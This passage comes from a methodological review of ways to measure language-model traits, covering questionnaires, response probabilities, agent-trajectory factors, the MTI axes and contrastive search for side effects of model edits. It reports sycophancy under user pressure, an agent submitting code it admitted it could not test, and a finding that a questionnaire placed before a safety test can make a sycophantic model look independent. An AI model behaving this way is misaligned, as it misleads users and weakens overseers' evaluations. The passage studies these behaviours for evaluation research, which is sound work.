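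The comparison with the Big Five is also uneven, because trait items name no policy. The researchers correlated each trait with the raw behaviour in most tasks, so differences between policies could not raise the correlation. They accept this asymmetry because tying questions to a behaviour is the advantage they wanted to test. Within a single model, the trait scores were also too unreliable to predict much. When a model answered the inventory in two conversations with the same settings, the correlations between its scores ranged from .01 for openness to .10 for neuroticism. By the formula for noisy measures used in the previous section, a reliability of .01 limits the correlation with any behaviour to about √.01, or .1.

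The correlations above describe how one model's behaviour varies with its own answers as the settings and policies change, but someone choosing between two models needs to know which of them is more sycophantic. A questionnaire can do well on one of these and fail on the other. When the researchers compared the 11 models' averages, only one of seven relationships for the planned-behaviour questions was significant, the one between intention and risk-taking. Neuroticism, which was useless within models, did predict risk-taking between them. Models that described themselves as more neurotic turned over fewer cards (a standardised slope of .63). Openness was related to implicit bias in the opposite direction to that seen in humans. With 11 models and 15 relationships tested, one or two of these results could be due to chance, but they show that the Big Five's failure within models does not settle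 whether it can tell models apart.

### Common cause or priming

A model's answers about its behaviour can match that behaviour for two reasons. Both may have a common cause in the model, for example if training has made it cautious and also taught it to describe itself as cautious. Or the answers may prime the behaviour. The model processes the whole conversation at every step, so if it has just written that it intends to judge independently, that statement is part of the input for its next choice.

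When the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations, the same model does the task without the questionnaire in its context. This should remove any agreement between its answers and its behaviour that comes from priming, but not agreement that comes from a common cause. The next table gives the results, and the persona figures are explained below.

| Task | Questions | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
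|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | .22 | .12 | .10 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

The evidence of priming is strong for sycophancy, because the behaviour itself changed. The models gave in to the user in 0 per cent of the dilemmas after questions about independent judgement, 43 per cent after questions about deferring and 55 per cent with no questionnaire in the conversation. In the card game, they turned over an average of 8.1 cards after the loss-averse questions, 18.9 after the gain-seeking ones and 8.9 without any. Questions unrelated to the task can also prime the models. After the Big Five inventory, which mentions neither cards nor dilemmas, they turned over 13.2 cards and gave in 17 per cent of the time.

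A safety test that begins with a questionnaire could therefore make a sycophantic model look independent. When a self-report is meant to predict behaviour in use, the researchers recommend collecting it in a separate conversation from the behavioural test. Contreras's questionnaire on the habits of language models already kept the two separate, and it failed to predict how people rated the same models.

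Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, but the average correlation of .53 comes mainly from three models. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations of .97, .95 and .86, while seven of the others were at .15 or below. The problem of the two policies also applies here. A task in its own conversation contains no trace of either policy. The high correlations may therefore largely mean that these three models endorse the policy their ordinary behaviour fits. That is some evidence of self-knowledge, but much weaker evidence than 54 independent successes would be.

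When the models' answers and behaviour were tested in separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average correlation between the two over all the tasks. Qwen 235B's fell from .72 to −.14. Any correlation that remains may not come from a disposition of the model, because both conversations used the same system prompt, which could have influenced both answers and behaviour.

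### Giving the model a character

Changes in temperature and seed may be too weak to give a model anything stable to report, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 short character descriptions, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The characters made the self-reports more repeatable. The correlation between conversations rose from .53 to .67 for intention scores and from .01 to .61 for openness. But the characters did not restore the agreement between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and for honesty the agreement weakened.

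This is a limited test, because being a discus thrower doesn't imply anything about how often someone should give in to a user. The earlier experiment by Han and colleagues is more informative because its characters were defined by the trait being tested, and the behaviour still barely changed.

The intention theory is a theory about people. Its standard questions on subjective norms refer to people who matter to the respondent. A model has no family or friends, so the researchers had to replace these people with an expectation "from outside myself". Attitude and intention also correlated more strongly in the models than in people, which may mean that the models hardly distinguish thinking a policy sensible from intending to follow it. The questionnaire prompts told each model to answer as a study participant and not to mention being an AI, so its answers may describe an imagined human volunteer.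 The researchers call for instruments designed around how language models respond. One could keep the format but change the content, for example by asking a model whether it intends to answer the next 20 questions without disclaimers, and then counting the disclaimers in a separate conversation.

### Comparing answers with the probabilities of responses

Card games and word-sorting tests are unlike what most users ask of a model. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares questionnaire results with a model's behaviour on ordinary queries, measured by the probabilities the model assigns to responses it did not write. The method needs access to those probabilities, so the study covered eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families.

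The responses came from an existing collection of 104 queries, drawn from chatbot logs and advice forums, with five possible responses to each. For that collection, 681 people had rated how close each response was to their own thinking and completed short questionnaires on the Big Five and Schwartz's ten basic values. These data, rather than a judge model's ratings, determined which values and traits each response expressed. A response counted as expressing a value or trait if people's ratings of the response had a correlation of at least .30 with their scores on that value or trait.

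A model's score on a construct c is

S(c) = average over queries q of [ average over responses r of log P(r | q) ]

where P(r | q) is the probability that the model assigns to response r after query q, and the inner average takes in only those responses to q that express c. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. A model that tends towards benevolence should give relatively high probability to benevolent responses. It never has to describe itself, and no rating scale is involved.

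The researchers then ranked the constructs for each model, once by questionnaire scores and once by probabilities. The rankings from two value questionnaires of different lengths had an average correlation of .74 with each other, but only .31 and .28 with the ranking from probabilities. For the Big Five, two questionnaires correlated at .77 with each other and at .26 and .11 with the probabilities. Correlations for individual models ranged from −.80 to .90 on the Big Five, which is unsurprising with only five traits to rank. For both values and traits, the questionnaires agreed significantly more with each other than with the probabilities, even after the researchers corrected for response length.

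They also tested whether items for the same construct received similar scores, using η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in item scores that the constructs explain. Random labels also explain some of the variance, on average a share of (K − 1)/(N − 1) for K constructs and N items. For the longer value questionnaire, η² was .53 for the models' answers, compared with 9/39, or .23, for random labels. For the longer Big Five inventory, it was .49, compared with .09. With the response probabilities, the constructs explained no more than random labels would.

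### How models recognise what an item tests

The models may answer established items consistently because they recognise what each one tests, as described earlier. They were much worse at identifying which value or trait a response to a query expressed, with an average F1 of only .09. The inventory item on having "a forgiving nature" almost names agreeableness, but a response to a dilemma about inviting a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend contains no similar clue to the value or trait it expresses.

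To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote 84 items so that the construct was harder to recognise. For example, the item "is talkative" now described someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variance explained by the Big Five traits fell from .49 to .24, with a drop in all eight models. For values, it fell only from .53 to .43, with a drop in five of the eight models, which could be chance. Rewriting may also make an item a poorer measure of its trait, which alone would lower consistency. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the drop this explains. But agreement between questionnaire and response probabilities rose somewhat after the rewriting, and poorer items should have lowered it.

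Post-training appears to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the share explained by values from .42 to .61 on the original items, but left it at .45 on the rewritten ones. The difference went the same way in all four pairs. That gives a p-value of .0625, the lowest a one-sided test on four pairs can produce, so the result is suggestive at best.

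The lack of structure in the response probabilities is harder to interpret. It may mean that the models have no stable values of this kind, or that the measure is too noisy to detect them. The probability of a long response depends heavily on its wording, and with roughly 29 tagged responses per value, differences in style may not average out. As a check, the researchers scored the same responses using ratings from people whose data they had not used for the tagging. The value structure reappeared but was weak, at .08 compared with .02 for random labels. The responses can therefore reveal values, but only weakly, even in people. They are also fixed texts that a model might never write, although the most probable of the five typically ranked fourth when the researchers mixed them with ten responses the model had written.

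The two methods again gave different results when the models were given demographic personas. When told to answer as a young, old, left-wing or right-wing person, among others, the models changed their questionnaire answers much as those groups differ in the European Social Survey. The average cosine between the models' shifts and the human differences, where 1 means the same direction, was .60 on the longer value questionnaire but −.03 for the response probabilities. The −.03 averages very different values, including +.62 for a female persona and −.59 for a male one. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so these figures suggest that both personas moved the probabilities in roughly the same direction. The models seem to have responded more to being given a persona than to which persona it was.

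## Observation: traits inferred from agents at work

Questionnaires, card games and ready-made responses put a model in a situation that researchers designed for the measurement. Researchers can also infer traits from records of agents at work. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It writes a command or calls a tool, and a program called the harness executes it and returns the result. The model then decides what to do next. The record of the whole run, including the model's reasoning, messages, tool calls and their results, is called a trajectory.

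In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) infer traits from records of agents at work, without asking the models anything. Their method, A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data), counts what agents do and which words they use, keeps the counts that seem to depend on the model, and looks for factors among them.

### From trajectories to features

The researchers collected 345,667 published trajectories from 21 benchmarks, on tasks such as repairing software, browsing the web and serving customers. They removed trajectories that were too short, involved several agents or came from models trained for a single task. They then grouped the rest by model, task type and harness, dropped small groups and models seen on only one task type, and sampled at most 30 trajectories from each remaining group. This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models, across 12 task types and 50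 harnesses.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, supplies 51 per cent of the runs in this sample, with 11,254 from community submissions and 3,042 from official results, although Zhao and colleagues say that no single source dominates. The trajectories, which they also describe as "in the wild", are benchmark runs, in which no customer changes the request halfway through.

The action labels come from a taxonomy called Act-ONOMY. An overlapping team, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), built it in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* from an existing theory of what language agents can do and 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. It has ten actions: grounding (exchanging information with users, tools or surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. These divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer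 categories.

In one example, an agent changed some code in the web framework Django. It wrote that "it would be prudent to test that the changes have the desired effect", then noted that it could not run a server. Both count as evaluating. It then submitted the change untested, which counts as executing.

For A-B-D, the language model GPT-OSS-120B labelled 947,383 steps one at a time, with the eight preceding steps as context. It picked out up to three short quotes from each step and gave each quote an action and a sub-action. The features use only the ten actions.

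Suppose an invented run has four steps, with one quote for each label:

1. planning, retrieval
2. reasoning, planning
3. evaluating
4. planning, executing

Planning accounts for three of the seven labels, so its share is .43. The only step that includes evaluating is followed by one that includes planning, so the probability of planning after evaluating is 1. Two steps that include planning are followed by another step, and one of those next steps includes planning, so the probability of planning after planning is .5. Values like these, along with measures of which actions occur together and how early or late each occurs, give 211 features per run.

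Another 107 features describe word use. After deleting code, file paths and similar material, the researchers ran the agents' prose through LIWC-22, a dictionary-based program that psychologists use to analyse writing. It reports the percentage of words in categories such as articles, negations and positive emotion, along with a few summary scores.

### Separating the model from its surroundings

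A model that ran mostly in a harness that demands a written plan at every step will look like a planner whatever its own habits. Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted a linear mixed-effects model to each feature:

y = μ + α + β + γ + e

y is the feature's value in one run, μ is a constant, α is the effect of the task type, β is the effect of the harness, γ is the effect of the language model and e is the remainder. Each task type has a fixed α and each harness has a fixed β, while the γ values are treated as draws from a normal distribution. The researchers then subtracted the estimated α and β from each run's value and added back the average amount subtracted, which keeps the overall mean unchanged.

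The researchers did not subtract γ, but they still had to include it in the equation. If most runs in one harness came from a model that plans a lot, then without γ the planning would be counted as an effect of the harness, and subtracting that effect would remove the model's own habit. The researchers dropped harnesses that had run only one model, because the two effects could not be separated.

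The correction treats the effects as additive, so it assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. But an instruction to plan may change one model greatly and another hardly at all, and the correction would leave that difference in the data, where it would look like a difference between the models alone.

### Three filters

Each adjusted feature then had to pass three tests. The stability test excludes behaviour that looks typical of a model only because of a few unusual runs. The researchers randomly split each model's runs on each type of task into halves and averaged the feature in each half. Stability is the correlation between the two sets of averages, corrected with the Spearman-Brown formula and averaged over ten random splits, and it had to be at least .7.

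The cross-task consistency test excludes features that separate the models on some kinds of task but not on others. For every pair of task types with at least four models in common, the researchers correlated the models' averages for a feature on one type with their averages on the other. The mean correlation had to reach .3, which is about as consistent as people's behaviour usually is across situations. The test is easier to pass than it looks because Terminal-Bench 2.0 contributes runs to six of the twelve task types, so some pairs partly compare a model with itself on the same benchmark, working at the same kind of command line.

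A feature can pass both tests and still be of little use if the models barely differ on it. For this the researchers used the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_within)

where σ²_model is the variance between models and σ²_within is the variance between runs of the same model. They required at least .10, meaning that the model accounts for a tenth of the variation between single runs. One run then reveals very little about the model, but an average can reveal much more. The reliability of an average over n independent runs is

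n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

which comes to .77 for 30 runs with an ICC of .10. Such features can describe how a model tends to behave but cannot predict a particular run.

Of the 318 features, 179 were stable, 118 of these were also consistent across tasks, and 79 passed all three tests. The 79 include 48 of the 107 word features but only 31 of the 211 action features. Models seem to differ more reliably in how they write than in how they organize their work, although many action features concern rare actions, such as learning, and had little chance of passing.

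### The six factors

Zhao and colleagues averaged each remaining feature for each model and ran separate factor analyses on actions and words. To decide how many factors to keep, they used parallel analysis, which compares each factor's strength with what random data of the same size would produce. They kept two factors for actions, which explain 78 per cent of the variance, and four for words, which explain 71 per cent. A model's score on a factor is its distance from the average model in standard deviations.

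| Factor | What raises the score | What lowers it | High-scoring models | Low-scoring models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating plans often, especially after evaluating or reflecting; mixing many actions | Retrieving and executing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.98), Kimi K3 (1.72) | GPT-5.1 (−2.65), o4-mini (−1.75) |
| Deliberate | Reasoning about results before and after acting | Exchanges with tools or users; executing | Kimi K2.7 Code (3.22), Llama 3.1 70B (3.13) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (−1.53), GPT-5 Nano (−1.51) |
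| Talkative | Articles, pronouns and auxiliary verbs | Numbers and long words | GPT-4o (3.17), Llama 3.1 405B (2.87) | GPT-5 Codex (−1.86), GPT-5.1 Codex (−1.50) |
| Responsible | "We", "you", "please" and other social words | "I" and words of certainty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 (4.33), GPT-4o (3.23) | Qwen3.6 27B (−1.54), Qwen3.7 Plus (−1.48) |
| Energetic | Narrating one's own checks, with words such as "great" | Conjunctions, adjectives and quantities | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (1.92), MiniMax-M2.1 (1.66) | GPT-5.6 Sol (−2.22), Kimi K3 (−1.97) |
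| Absolutist | "Not", "never", "all" and "always" | LIWC's score for analytic style; adjectives | Gemini 3 Pro (4.18), DeepSeek-V3.2 (3.49) | GPT-5.6 Sol (−1.85), MiniMax-M2.1 (−1.50) |

The factors' names are a poor guide to what they measure. An agent that makes one good plan and then carries out fifty commands scores low on "planful", because the factor reflects how often an agent states plans, not how good they are. "Talkative" reflects the use of full sentences rather than length, so an agent that writes briefly but in complete sentences can score high. "Responsible" would be better called "companionable", and a high score on it doesn't show whether an agent tests its work or follows its instructions.

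The two action factors are also less of a discovery than they seem from the 78 per cent figure. An agent that plans in most of its steps will usually plan after evaluating, reflecting or any other action, and will plan often in the middle of the run as well as at the start. The features therefore rise together largely because of how the researchers defined them. Most features that load mainly on the planful factor measure some form of planning, and most that load mainly on the deliberate factor measure reasoning, so the two factors are close to simple counts of planning and reasoning. The word features overlap too, because LIWC counts articles and pronouns both separately and as function words.

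Almost every OpenAI model scores below zero on planful. This might be a habit of the models, but it might also be because OpenAI has generally withheld the raw reasoning of its commercial reasoning models, so any plans in that reasoning cannot be labelled. The adjustment for task and harness does not correct for this. The missing reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models also score low (−1.28 and −1.71), and anyone running them can record their reasoning. Comparing all models on only their visible messages and tool calls would show how much the missing reasoning matters.

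### Do the factors depend on particular tasks?

Zhao and colleagues removed each of the 12 task types in turn and repeated everything from the adjustment to the factor analysis. They compared the results using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which Contreras had used to compare the halves of a questionnaire's runs. Both action factors reappeared every time, with a congruence of at least .97. The word factors were less stable. Only six of the 12 repetitions produced four word factors, and the others produced between three and six. Talkative and responsible averaged a congruence of .97, and energetic averaged .93. Absolutist fell to .61 without the software tasks and had no counterpart without the dialogue tasks.

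Leaving out a task type tests whether the factors depend on that kind of work, but the set of models stays nearly the same. Contreras also left out one developer at a time. A similar test would be valuable here because several families of closely related models make up much of the sample. The factor analysis has only about 80 respondents for 48 word features, and psychologists usually want at least 100.

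Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the published scores, once under its general name and once under the name of its dated release, apparently because the researchers did not merge the two labels. If both labels refer to the same model, the two entries are an accidental test of repeatability, and their scores should be close. On five factors they differ by .3 to .7 standard deviations, which is tolerable. On the absolutist factor, one entry scores 2.38 and the other −0.66, so an individual model's score on that factor is unreliable.

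### Self-reports, success and release date

The factor scores barely correlated with the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The correlations averaged .11 in absolute size, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Zhao and colleagues judged four of the factors to be similar in meaning to human traits, for instance energetic to extraversion (r = .07) and planful to conscientiousness (r = .12). Responsible correlated at −.20 with agreeableness, the opposite of the expected direction. In people, self-reported traits and matching behaviour correlate at around .30.

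The paper treats this as a gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour. The result fits the earlier self-report experiments, but it is weaker evidence than those that asked about the same behaviour they tested. An agent that writes "we" and "please" while repairing code may not be agreeable in the questionnaire's sense, so the two measures may be poorly matched rather than the self-reports inaccurate. The sample is also small. The reported p-values imply about 65 models, which gives a correlation of .07 a 95 per cent interval of about −.18 to .31. That interval narrowly includes the figure for people, but if the true correlations were .30, all four matched pairs would be unlikely to come out so low by chance.

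Planfulness was the only factor that rose with task success (.38), while responsibility fell with it (−.31). Newer models were more planful (.42) and less responsible (−.68), energetic (−.53), talkative (−.36) and deliberate (−.24). Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness "directly aids task success" and that the other changes are drifts in style, which training models for agent work probably caused.

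The first conclusion goes too far. Newer models are generally more capable for many reasons, so planful scores and success could rise together even if stating plans had no effect on success. The success figures are also averages that aren't adjusted for how hard each model's tasks were. An experiment could test whether stating plans helps by running the same model on the same tasks with and without an instruction to state a plan at every step.

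### How much comes from the data

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as bottom-up, unlike instruments with dimensions chosen in advance. This is accurate for how features were selected and grouped, since no one decided beforehand that planning would matter or that there would be six factors. It is much less accurate for the features themselves, because LIWC's categories were made to describe human writers and the ten actions were fixed before the labelling began. Even a very regular habit cannot become a factor if neither the LIWC categories nor the ten actions capture it.

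Submitting work without checking it is a good example. Gao and colleagues could detect it in the Django run because their finer labels distinguish recognising a limit from planning a test, and submitting from other kinds of execution. A-B-D uses only the ten actions, and at that level the agent evaluated and then executed, as a careful agent would. In 32 further runs, the sequence of recognising a limit and then submitting occurred in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. A difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in three, so the pattern remains a hypothesis, but someone supervising an agent would want to know about this kind of behaviour.

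The quality of the labels is a more serious concern. Gao and colleagues report that two human coders agreed well on the ten actions (κ = .87), and a language model agreed nearly as well with the main coder (.74). But these tests used sentences from research papers, which describe behaviour more clearly than an agent does in the middle of a task. When one person labelled 56 steps from eight of the A-B-D trajectories, agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was only .30 overall, with .22 for planning, .14 for reasoning and −.16 (worse than chance) for evaluating.

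According to the published counts, GPT-OSS-120B marked planning in 22 of the 56 steps and the human annotator in 11. The value of κ implies that both marked it in only 7. For reasoning, the counts were 18 and 8, with an overlap of 4. In this small sample, most of the steps behind the scores for the two action factors, planful and deliberate, would not have counted if the human annotator had done the labelling.

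Even with noisy labels, averages over hundreds of runs can rank the agents correctly if the labelling model makes the same mistakes equally often for every agent. The high stability of the features shows that random noise averages out. But stability would be just as high if GPT-OSS-120B consistently mistook one model's turns of phrase for planning, and the filters would then keep that mistake as a trait of the model. Announcements such as "let me check" are the most obvious candidate, but they probably do not explain the ranking, since the most planful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3, score low on energetic, the factor that includes such phrases. There may still be less obvious confusions, and 56 steps labelled by one person cannot rule them out. A much better test would have several people label a few hundred steps from models at both ends of each factor.

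The factor names also describe the model in terms of human traits. Calling a high rate of social words "responsible" does not affect the scores, but it encourages readers to compare the factor with agreeableness and to see a contradiction in the model when that comparison fails.

### Axes chosen in advance

*MTI* (Jeong, 2026) instead starts with fixed dimensions, drawn from earlier experiments with agents and from published research. Its Model Temperament Index has four: reactivity (how much answers change with wording or setting), compliance (how far a model gives way to instructions and pressure), sociality (how much attention it gives to relationships without being told to) and resilience (how well its work holds up under stress). Every model gets the same prompts, so there are no differences in task and harness to remove by calculation, as there are in A-B-D.

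In the compliance test, a model states an opinion, for example on whether remote work is more productive, and the user then objects in five increasingly forceful messages. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model changes its position. One test of resilience embeds a false statement in the request, such as that South Korea moved its capital from Seoul to Sejong in 2020. The score is the quality of the answer divided by the quality of an answer given without the false statement.

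Jeong tested ten small open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma 2 gave up its opinion in every scenario but handled false premises well (.93), while Qwen3 never gave up its opinion and handled false premises worst (.81). If this holds up, a test of whether a model agrees with its user's opinions would miss its tendency to accept the user's false premises. A-B-D could not have detected this because it cannot ensure that every agent encounters the same false statement.

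The claim that the four axes are largely independent has much less support. Among the nine models with post-training, no correlation between axes exceeded .41 in size, but with so few models the 95 per cent interval around −.41 runs from about −.84 to .35. Jeong also describes two parts of compliance, obeying formatting rules and yielding to opinions, as fully independent because their correlation was .002. Its 95 per cent interval is roughly −.66 to .66, so the two could have a strong positive or negative correlation.

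The scoring rules create further problems. A program measures sociality by counting words such as "team", "morale" and "support". It compares answers to a neutral request with answers to one that adds an emotional detail, which in Jeong's example is that the team is exhausted and morale is low. A model that merely repeats the request will therefore score as more sociable. The program measures compliance by looking for phrases that express an opinion. The base version of Llama 3.1 never changed its position by this measure, but a base model may never have stated a clear position.

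Two of MTI's measures rely on models' ratings of their own answers, although Jeong presents it as a measure of behaviour rather than self-report. MTI also condenses each profile into a four-letter code, using cut-offs derived from the same ten models it classifies. Jeong acknowledges that this is circular, and the published codes do not always follow the cut-offs. Mistral's sociality score of .18 lies in the middle band, from .15 to .25, but its code classes it as solitary. The continuous scores are safer to use than the codes, and the tests of how models respond to pressure and false premises are most worth repeating on larger models.

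### Values drawn from what models write

The vocabulary can also come from models. Psychologists have long assumed that a language develops words for the important differences between people, so they have searched dictionaries for terms that describe traits or values. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dictionary with text written by language models. One model extracted statements that express a value, and another named the values behind them. When two names meant nearly the same thing, the researchers kept the more frequent one.

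They then measured these values in free-text answers from 33 models, each under 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values, giving 693 subjects. A principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, produced five dimensions: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. After the researchers removed values that made the dimensions less distinct or a scale less reliable, Cronbach's alpha ranged from .72 for rationality to .96 for social responsibility.

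This approach is more bottom-up than A-B-D because nobody supplied a list of values. It still uses human words such as "empathy" and "adventure", and it covers only what models express, so a habit like adding disclaimers would appear only if the naming model assigned a value to it. The steering prompts are a bigger problem, as the personas were in the PaLM study, because the five dimensions may describe how models follow descriptions of values rather than how the models themselves differ. Repeating the analysis without the steering prompts would show which explanation is right, although 33 models are few for such a long list of values.

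In one of three comparisons with Schwartz's human values, Ye and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed structure fits the data. Their system had a comparative fit index of .68 on held-out data, while Schwartz's values reached .56 when grouped into four and .23 when kept as ten. The new system's index is still far below the usual requirement of .95, and on another standard measure of misfit it did slightly worse than both versions of Schwartz's system (.12, against .10 and .11). The comparison also favours the new system, because the researchers derived its structure from one half of the data and tested it on the other half, and both halves came from the same models and steering prompts. For Schwartz's system, they assigned the values to groups by word similarity.

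They also used each system to train a model towards values inferred from human preferences. The model trained with their system scored −1.26 for harmlessness and 2.16 for helpfulness, compared with −1.40 and 2.13 for the model trained with Schwartz's values. These differences are small, and the published comparison gives no margin of error.

The remaining test is the most relevant to choosing a model. A simple classifier used the value scores of two models to predict which was safer on an established safety benchmark. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the new values and 81 or 74 per cent with the two versions of Schwartz's, although the reported spreads, from 9 to 16 points, overlap. But the researchers measured the values in answers to prompts from the same benchmark. When a model refuses to help with a crime, that kind of answer counts towards both social responsibility and safety,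 so the values may summarise the safety result rather than predict it. A fairer test would predict safety only from answers to ordinary psychological prompts. Ye and colleagues could run it, because they also measured values with such prompts, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of .87 within each model.

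## Contrastive search: finding differences and testing them on new data

Ye and colleagues could find only values, and A-B-D could find only habits covered by its ten actions and its word categories. A classifier that identifies the author of a text has no such limits, but it does not describe the difference. Contrastive search aims to describe differences without fixing the dimensions in advance. Researchers give two models the same prompts, show some of the answers to another language model, and ask it to describe how the two sets differ. They then test the description on answers that were not used to write it.

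VibeCheck (Dunlap and colleagues, 2025) is an early tool of this kind. It describes differences between models as readable traits, or "vibes", and checks whether those traits predict which model wrote an answer. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) call it the method most similar to their own. But they argue that it doesn't match prompts closely enough to separate a change in the model from a change of subject, and that its statistical tests aren't strict enough. They need strict tests because they are looking for unintended changes after developers alter a model, which may be small, and a false alarm wastes time.

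### From paired answers to a tested hypothesis

The prompts come from three collections. The first has 135 categories of 1,000 statements each, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect", and the model has to answer whether it would say such a thing. The second has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the third has 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia for the model to complete. The statements are already grouped by category. Software sorts the questions into 15 groups and the openings into 50 by similarity of meaning. Each group is one context.

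Both models answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings. Within each context, Pope and colleagues set some prompts aside for testing. They never split the answers to one prompt between the test set and the rest, since near-duplicates in both would make the test too easy. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a hypothesis of up to about 100 words on how they differ. A cheaper model, the discriminator, then reads the hypothesis together with one held-out prompt and answer. It is not told which model wrote the answer, and it scores from 0 to 100 how well the text fits the description of the first model.

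If the hypothesis is useful, answers from the first model should get higher scores. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the first model scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the second, with ties counting as one half. Suppose three answers from the first model score 90, 70 and 40, and three from the second score 60, 30 and 20. The first model's answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 40 against 60, so the AUC is 8/9, or about .89. Random scoring gives an AUC of .5 on average.

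The number of pairs won is also the statistic of the Mann-Whitney test, which gives the probability of that many wins if the scores were unrelated to the author. With N held-out answers, half from each model, the standard error of the AUC under chance is about 1/√(3N). For 400 answers this is .029, so an AUC of .59 is about three standard errors above chance. Such a difference is very probably real, but it would be almost useless for identifying which model wrote a single answer.

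This set-up would miss some of the regularities discussed earlier. Answers stop after 112 tokens, so the method cannot detect a disclaimer at the end of a long answer, or verbosity beyond that length. GPT-5 is also instructed to focus on content more than on style or formatting. A sample of 20 answers will usually not include a habit that appears in one answer in a hundred.

### Many hypotheses at once

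A search that produces 135 hypotheses needs a stricter standard than a study that tests only one. If none of the 135 were true and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, about seven would pass anyway. The Bonferroni correction divides the .05 threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false pass at 5 per cent or less but also rejects many real differences.

Pope and colleagues instead use the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. With m hypotheses and a tolerated rate q, the rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with a limit of (i/m) × q. It accepts the hypothesis with the last p-value that is within its limit, and all those before it. Here is an invented example with five hypotheses and q = .05.

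| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .001 | .01 | .01 |
| 2 | .012 | .02 | .01 |
| 3 | .021 | .03 | .01 |
| 4 | .039 | .04 | .01 |
| 5 | .20 | .05 | .01 |

Four hypotheses pass, compared with one under Bonferroni. The second would have passed even with a p-value of .0205, slightly above its own limit, because the fourth passes. The limits loosen down the list because one false result among four accepted hypotheses does less damage than a false result that is the only one accepted. The 5 per cent is an average over many repetitions, so any one list may contain more errors. The guarantee also requires that the tests be independent or depend on one another only in certain ways.

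### Finding a persona that the researchers had planted

To test whether the method finds a known difference, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy instructed to answer as someone with a particular trait, for example a Hindu, a narcissist or a person who wants power. They did this four times for each of 36 personas. The prompts were statements about all 36 traits, but the results exclude statements about the copy's own trait, leaving 35 unrelated contexts.

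On average, 34.6 of the 35 contexts produced a hypothesis that passed. The mean AUC was .94 on held-out answers from the same context and .88 on answers from other contexts. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each hypothesis named the planted persona. At least one hypothesis named it in every run, and on average 65 per cent of the unrelated contexts revealed it. For example, the model with the Hindu persona responded to a statement about same-sex attraction with an answer about the Vedas and dharma, while the unmodified model replied that it had no personal opinions.

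Success in every run is a lenient criterion. If the judge wrongly saw a match in only 5 per cent of hypotheses, a set of 35 would contain at least one false match 83 per cent of the time. The judge agreed with two of the paper's authors on 83 and 77 per cent of a sample of 60 hypotheses, about as often as they agreed with each other (77 per cent), so a false-match rate of 5 per cent is possible. The 65 per cent figure is better evidence, but results ranged from 88 per cent for the wish to influence the world to 10 per cent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, a stance the model probably tended to refuse.

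The AUC of .94 is partly due to how the personas were planted. The modified copy was told to speak as if the opinions were its own and not to mention that it was taking a perspective, while the unmodified copy tended to answer as an AI. A discriminator could separate the two by which one talked like a person, whatever the persona was. Even the hypotheses that missed the persona reached an AUC of .90. Comparing two copies with different personas would remove this cue.

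A persona set by a prompt is probably also easier to find than one that comes from training. The prompt comes before every answer and affects nearly all of them, whereas training may leave a tendency that appears only on certain subjects. The experiment shows that the method can detect and name a strong, pervasive difference, which is easier than finding the side effects it was built to detect.

### Three altered models

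Pope and colleagues then applied the method to three models that they or others had altered for a specific purpose. The first was Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the written-out reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, a process called reasoning distillation. The second was Llama 3 8B, to which the researchers made ten knowledge edits, each changing the model's parameters directly to replace a fact. The third was a version of Llama 2 7B that its makers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

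| Alteration | Statements (of 135) | Sentence openings (of 50) | Misconception questions (of 15) | Mean AUC of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | .70 to .74 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | .63 to .71 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | .58 to .59 |

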